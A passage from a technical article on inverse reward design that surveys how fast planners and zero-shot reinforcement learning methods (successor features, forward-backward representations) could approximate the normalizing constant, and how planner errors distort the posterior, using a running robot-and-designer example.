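He and Dragan moved to a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward has six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, and closeness to other cars, to obstacles and to the edge of the road. The other cars drive straight at constant speed, and the program has the exact equations for how the controls move its own car.

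Those equations and the features are differentiable, so the planner can compute how a small change in steering or acceleration would change the reward. It uses this to improve the controls over 200 gradient steps, planning 10 time steps ahead and replanning every 5. It produces 2.57 trajectories per second on a single problem and 157.72 per second, about 61 times as many, on 500 problems at once.

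That speed makes the method practical. He and Dragan represent the posterior by 500 sampled rewards (particles). To choose the next environment to show the designer, the program plans for every particle in each of 64 candidate environments, solving 32,000 problems in 4 minutes. At the speed for single problems, this would take about three and a half hours, and with a 5-hour training run for each problem, it would take 18 years. He and Dragan don't report how many proxies they sampled to approximate the normalizing constant.

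Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds, with three ways of choosing the next environment. The experts' true rewards were unknown, so He and Dragan counted violations such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Choosing environments by expected information gain gave fewer violations on average than choosing them at random or by difficulty.

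They also simulated designers with a known true reward. The posterior mean had significantly lower regret than the proxy, even though the inference assumed β = 1 and the designers' β was 0.1 or less. This suggests that the method can still help when a robot misjudges its designer's reliability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sampled constant.

So the method works outside grid worlds, but both studies had few features, known dynamics and a fast planner. Planning took at most a fraction of a second in the driving study, and in the arm study it was fast enough for people to try out slider settings. He and Dragan say that their batch planning isn't feasible for general problems with non-differentiable dynamics or rewards, and that naively running reinforcement learning inside the inference loop is intractable. They mention learned planners as a possible way to speed up the method, but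 leave them to future work.

### One training run for many rewards

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the most developed approach to building such planners. An agent first learns about an environment without knowing its task, and once someone specifies a reward, it has to produce a good policy without further training or planning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out that this would be easy if practicality didn't matter, since one could list all rewards up to some precision and train a policy for each. Sample-Z already does this for a random selection of rewards. A practical method has to learn something that carries over from one reward to the next.

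The most direct method is a universal value function, a neural network that takes a state, an action and a description of the reward, and returns the highest total reward the agent can still collect. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that training is ordinary reinforcement learning with randomly drawn rewards as an extra input. For Rob, the description would be the proxy weights v. Once the network is trained, he picks the action with the highest value at each state until he reaches the target, and counts the features along the way to get φ_v.

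Z̃(w) needs w·φ_v, but the network's output only estimates v·φ_v. With an optimal planner, Rob could get φ_v by differentiating the output with respect to v wherever one behaviour is strictly best. For example, where route A is best, the total cost is 6d, which rises by 6 for each unit of d and doesn't depend on g, so A's counts are (6, 0). But a network can predict values well and still have inaccurate derivatives, so following the policy is safer.

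### Successor features

Successor features are the expected future totals of each feature under a policy. From the starting state, they are almost exactly the feature counts φ that inverse reward design uses. A network ψ(s, a, v) can learn them for every proxy v through a recursion:

ψ(s, a, v) = φ(s, a) + γ ψ(s′, a′, v)

Here φ(s, a) are the features of the current step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy for v takes there, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. That policy takes the action with the highest v·ψ at each state. After one training run, Rob gets any proxy's feature counts by evaluating the network at the start state.

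With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, route A's six dirt steps count as 4.7, so Rob has to either discount the rewards in the designer model too or train with a fixed horizon and no discount.

Touati and colleagues found that the performance of successor features varied widely with the agent's basic features. Rob avoids that problem because his candidate rewards are already weighted sums of known features, so in theory his policies are optimal for every proxy he might draw.

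However, one of their improvements wouldn't suit Rob. They found that performance improves when the network is trained to predict only the number v·ψ(s, a, v), which is all that a policy for v needs. Rob also has to score the behaviour under other weights, so he needs the individual counts. For a proxy with costs of 0.3 and 0.9, counts of (3, 1) give the same total cost as A's true counts of (6, 0), so this training can't distinguish them. Under the dirt-averse candidate, the first costs 2.6 and the second 4.8. At β = 2, the wrong counts would make that proxy's term in Z̃ about 81 times too large. Rob should train the network to predict the full vector, or get the counts by following the policy.

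A simpler variant trains successor features for a small library of policies and uses the best of these policies for each new proxy. Suppose Rob's library contains A and C but not B. Proxies that should produce B then produce A or C, whose shares become 1/3 and 2/3. At β = 2, the grass-averse posterior falls from 0.815 to 0.793. Generalized policy improvement refines this variant by choosing the best library policy at each state. It can outperform every policy in the library, but Rob then has to run the combined policy to find its feature counts.

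### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a method that doesn't need features in advance, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It builds on the successor measure, which records how often a policy is expected to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. This table is enormous in a large environment, so the method, called forward-backward representations, approximates each entry by the product of two short lists of numbers: a forward list F for the current state, action and policy, and a backward list B for the future state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the predicted number of visits is high when the two lists are similar.

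Rob would use them as follows:

1. Train F and B once, on recorded movements without any rewards.
2. For each feature j, multiply B(s) by the feature's value at s and average over the recorded states. The result is a list b_j.
3. For a proxy v, compute z = Σ_j v_j b_j, which describes the task to the network.
4. At the starting state s₀, take the action a with the highest F(s₀, a, z)·z.
5. Compute the proxy's count of feature j as F(s₀, a, z)·b_j.

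Steps 3 to 5 need only a few network evaluations and multiplications. If Alice adds a feature later, Rob computes one more list b_j from the recorded states without retraining, whereas a successor-feature network would need another output.

With any of these methods, each proxy adds very little time. Suppose one training run takes 50 hours, ten times as long as for a single reward, and each proxy then takes 10 milliseconds. Rob could process 1,001 proxies in 50 hours and 10 seconds instead of 209 days. The candidate term would add 17 minutes.

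The number of environments remains a problem. The framework of Di Ventura and colleagues varies the rewards but keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed. To compare 64 candidate environments, as He and Dragan do, Rob would need 64 training runs or a network that also takes the environment as input. At 50 hours each, 64 runs would take 133 days on one machine.

### Planner errors inside the exponential

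A learned planner makes mistakes, and Z̃(w) magnifies them. If the planner's counts for a proxy are wrong by δ, that proxy's term is wrong by a factor of exp(β w·δ). For example, if Rob takes two extra dirt steps on route A, the grass-averse cost of A rises from 1.2 to 1.6. The proxy's term then shrinks to 45% of its correct value at β = 2 and to 0.03% at β = 20.

Such wandering is an error only if Alice expected Rob to plan better. The designer model is based on the planner she had in mind, so if she tested her proxies on the learned planner, its actual behaviour is the correct input. The counts that a network predicts can be wrong whichever planner she had in mind, because they may describe a trajectory that no robot could follow.

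If the network makes the same error δ for every proxy, including Alice's, the error cancels because it changes the numerator and the constant by the same factor, as happens when every route gains a strip of lawn. This works only if Rob also takes φ̃ from the network. If he computes φ̃ exactly, the error stays in the constant.

Errors that vary between proxies don't cancel, even when they average zero, because the exponential increases more for an overestimate than it decreases for an equal underestimate. For Gaussian errors in w·φ with standard deviation σ, the average term is too large by a factor of exp(β²σ²/2). In the next table, each predicted count has an independent Gaussian error of half a step, Rob knows φ̃ exactly, and the number of sampled proxies is unlimited:

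| β | Inflation of Z̃, grass-averse | Inflation of Z̃, low-cost | Grass-averse posterior, with errors | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.761 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 1.06 | 0.533 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 | below 0.0001 | 0.994 |

The same errors in the counts affect candidates with larger weights more, so the posterior shifts towards rewards that assign little weight to any feature. Adding proxies doesn't help, because their counts have errors of the same size. Real network errors are probably similar for similar proxies, which would change the numbers but not the dependence on β.

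A planner that sometimes confuses two nearly equal routes does much less harm. Suppose Rob counts his steps correctly but takes A instead of B whenever A's proxy reward is at most 0.1 lower than B's. A's share rises from 0.25 to about 0.275, and at β = 2 the grass-averse posterior falls only from 0.815 to 0.804. This is another reason to follow each policy and count the features, at least in a simulator where that takes little time.

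Rob can also correct a learned planner with a few exact solves. He predicts counts φ̂ for N proxies with the network, and solves a separate random sample of n proxies exactly:

Ẑ(w) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(β w·φ̂_i) + (1/n) Σ_j [exp(β w·φ_j) − exp(β w·φ̂_j)]

The second sum estimates the network's error, so the average of Ẑ(w) over possible samples equals the true constant even if the network is inaccurate. With 100,000 predictions and 100 exact solves of 5 hours each, this method takes about 21 days of planning. The method works well if the network is usually right. At high β, a few large differences can dominate the second sum and even make the estimate negative.

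### How good the learned planners are

No published work appears to have used a zero-shot planner to approximate the normalizing constant in inverse reward design, so the evidence comes from tests of the planners on their own. Touati and colleagues compared several on 13 simulated control tasks. Forward-backward representations did best, scoring 85% as high as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the rewards.

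Z̃ depends on absolute differences in reward, so even this impressive result for a planner with no training on the task can leave a large error. If the best behaviour is worth 20 units and the planner falls 15% short, it loses 3 units. At β = 2, the corresponding term is about 400 times too small, unless other proxies have a similar loss.

Theory gives only limited reassurance. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* bounds the reward that a policy loses in terms of the error in the product of F and B. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the error of zero-shot methods into three parts, caused by searching too few policies, describing the reward imperfectly, and training imperfectly. The first part vanishes for successor features trained across all weights, and the second also vanishes if the reward is linear in known features, which would leave Rob with only training error. But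 in their small experiment in a four-room grid world, the methods had comparable total errors and differed mainly in the sources of those errors.

These bounds also limit how much Rob loses under v, the reward for which he chose his policy, but the constant depends on how his behaviour scores under w.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) are more pessimistic about the forward-backward method. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, they prove that an exact representation needs lists at least as long as the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 for a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. With shorter lists, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Training may also fail to converge, because the policy depends on F and F has to describe the policy.

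Their alternative, one-step forward-backward, learns the successor measure of the single fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. Across ten control domains, it raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average. But its lists predict where the original policy goes, so Rob would have to run each improved policy to measure its feature counts.

Zheng and colleagues also test whether F stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it, as it should. Rob could run the network on a proxy with costs of 0.3 and 0.9, then on one with costs of 0.15 and 0.45. If the predicted counts differ, the network has not learned to plan optimally. Passing this test doesn't prove that the counts are right.

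The training data also matter. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes errors that can arise when a network trained on a fixed dataset extrapolates beyond it, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward-backward methods rely on effective exploration. If Rob's recordings contain hardly any steps on grass, his predictions for proxies that favour grass will be guesses, but those proxies will still contribute to Z̃.

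*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) uses a forward-backward model's uncertainty about the value of each policy to decide what data to collect next. Rob could use the same kind of uncertainty estimate to choose which proxies to check with an exact solve, provided the uncertainty is high where the network's predictions are wrong.

### Sampling the trajectory sum

In a large environment, a program can estimate the sum in MaxEnt-Z by drawing trajectories from a convenient distribution q and averaging exp(w·φ(ξ))/q(ξ). If q doesn't depend on w, the program can store the feature counts and reuse them for every candidate, as Sample-Z does with proxies.

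The estimate is poor if q rarely produces the trajectories that score well under w, and raising the sum to the power β magnifies any error. If the estimated sum is 10% too high, the constant is 21% too high at β = 2 and 6.7 times its true value at β = 20. Alternatively, a network could learn the soft value V(start) for every w, so each candidate would take one evaluation. An error of e in V would multiply the constant by exp(βe), as with a learned planner.

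### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A fast planner would not help if the true reward lies outside the set of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the restriction to linear rewards as a limitation separate from planning. The designer model doesn't require linearity. He and Dragan include neural network weights in their reward space, although they tested only linear rewards. Mindermann and colleagues require only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior.

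It is hard to specify a prior and to sample when the reward function is a neural network with a million weights. The prior has to favor plausible functions, but independent random weights mostly give functions that no designer would want. The sampler has to explore a million dimensions, where many different settings of the weights represent the same function.

The proxy space has the same problem. If Rob draws random networks as proxies, nearly all of them may produce useless behaviour, in which case almost any purposeful behaviour from Alice's proxy will look like strong evidence. Faster planning would let him average over more proxies, but nearly all of them would still be useless.

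A learned planner also needs a way to take a non-linear reward as input. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one method, functional reward encoding, in which a network compresses a set of states and their rewards into a short code. Forward-backward representations need only the average of r(s)B(s) over recorded states, which a program can compute for any reward that depends on the state. However, Touati and colleagues note that when B(s) is a list of d numbers, the resulting policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

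Researchers have done Bayesian inference over neural rewards at larger scale, using other kinds of evidence. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards from example texts and from human preferences between texts. It treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. A network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the reward at each token and also learns the value of each possible next token. A penalty keeps the rewards and values consistent, so the method doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate reward. Cai and colleagues report better results than several standard methods, both for modelling rewards and for training language models.

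A language model's normalizing constant is manageable because the model chooses one token at a time. For each token, the constant is a sum over the vocabulary, and one pass through the network gives every term. The designer's choice of a proxy reward function can't be split into smaller choices like this, because how good a reward function is depends on the behaviour that the whole function produces.

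### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly have language models write reward functions for them. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) describes two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, which turn a task description into executable reward code. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a model to act as a reward engineer and add a reward that reflects the user's preferences. All of these methods produce proxy rewards, which can omit lava as easily as Alice's did.

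Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) come closer to inference in *GRACE*, which uses a language model in an evolutionary search for reward code that explains an expert's trajectories. They report accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated control, language-based tasks in a grid world, and tasks in Android apps. But GRACE learns from demonstrations, and it produces a reward function that people can inspect, without the posterior that Rob needs for cautious planning.

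Language models could also supply the proxy space. Rob could ask one for 1,000 reward functions for his training environment and use them as the sample in Sample-Z. Each route's share would then be the fraction of those functions that produce it. This sample may be closer to what a designer would consider than a uniform draw of weights, and the approach would work for non-linear rewards.

Rob's prompt should describe the environment and the available features but leave out Alice's preferences, because Z̃(w) averages over the proxies that were available to Alice regardless of what she wanted. If the prompt contains her request to stay off the grass, most of the programs will avoid grass, and route A will look like an ordinary choice. At β = 2, if 90% of the programs produced A and 5% each produced B and C, the grass-averse posterior would fall from 0.815 to 0.534.
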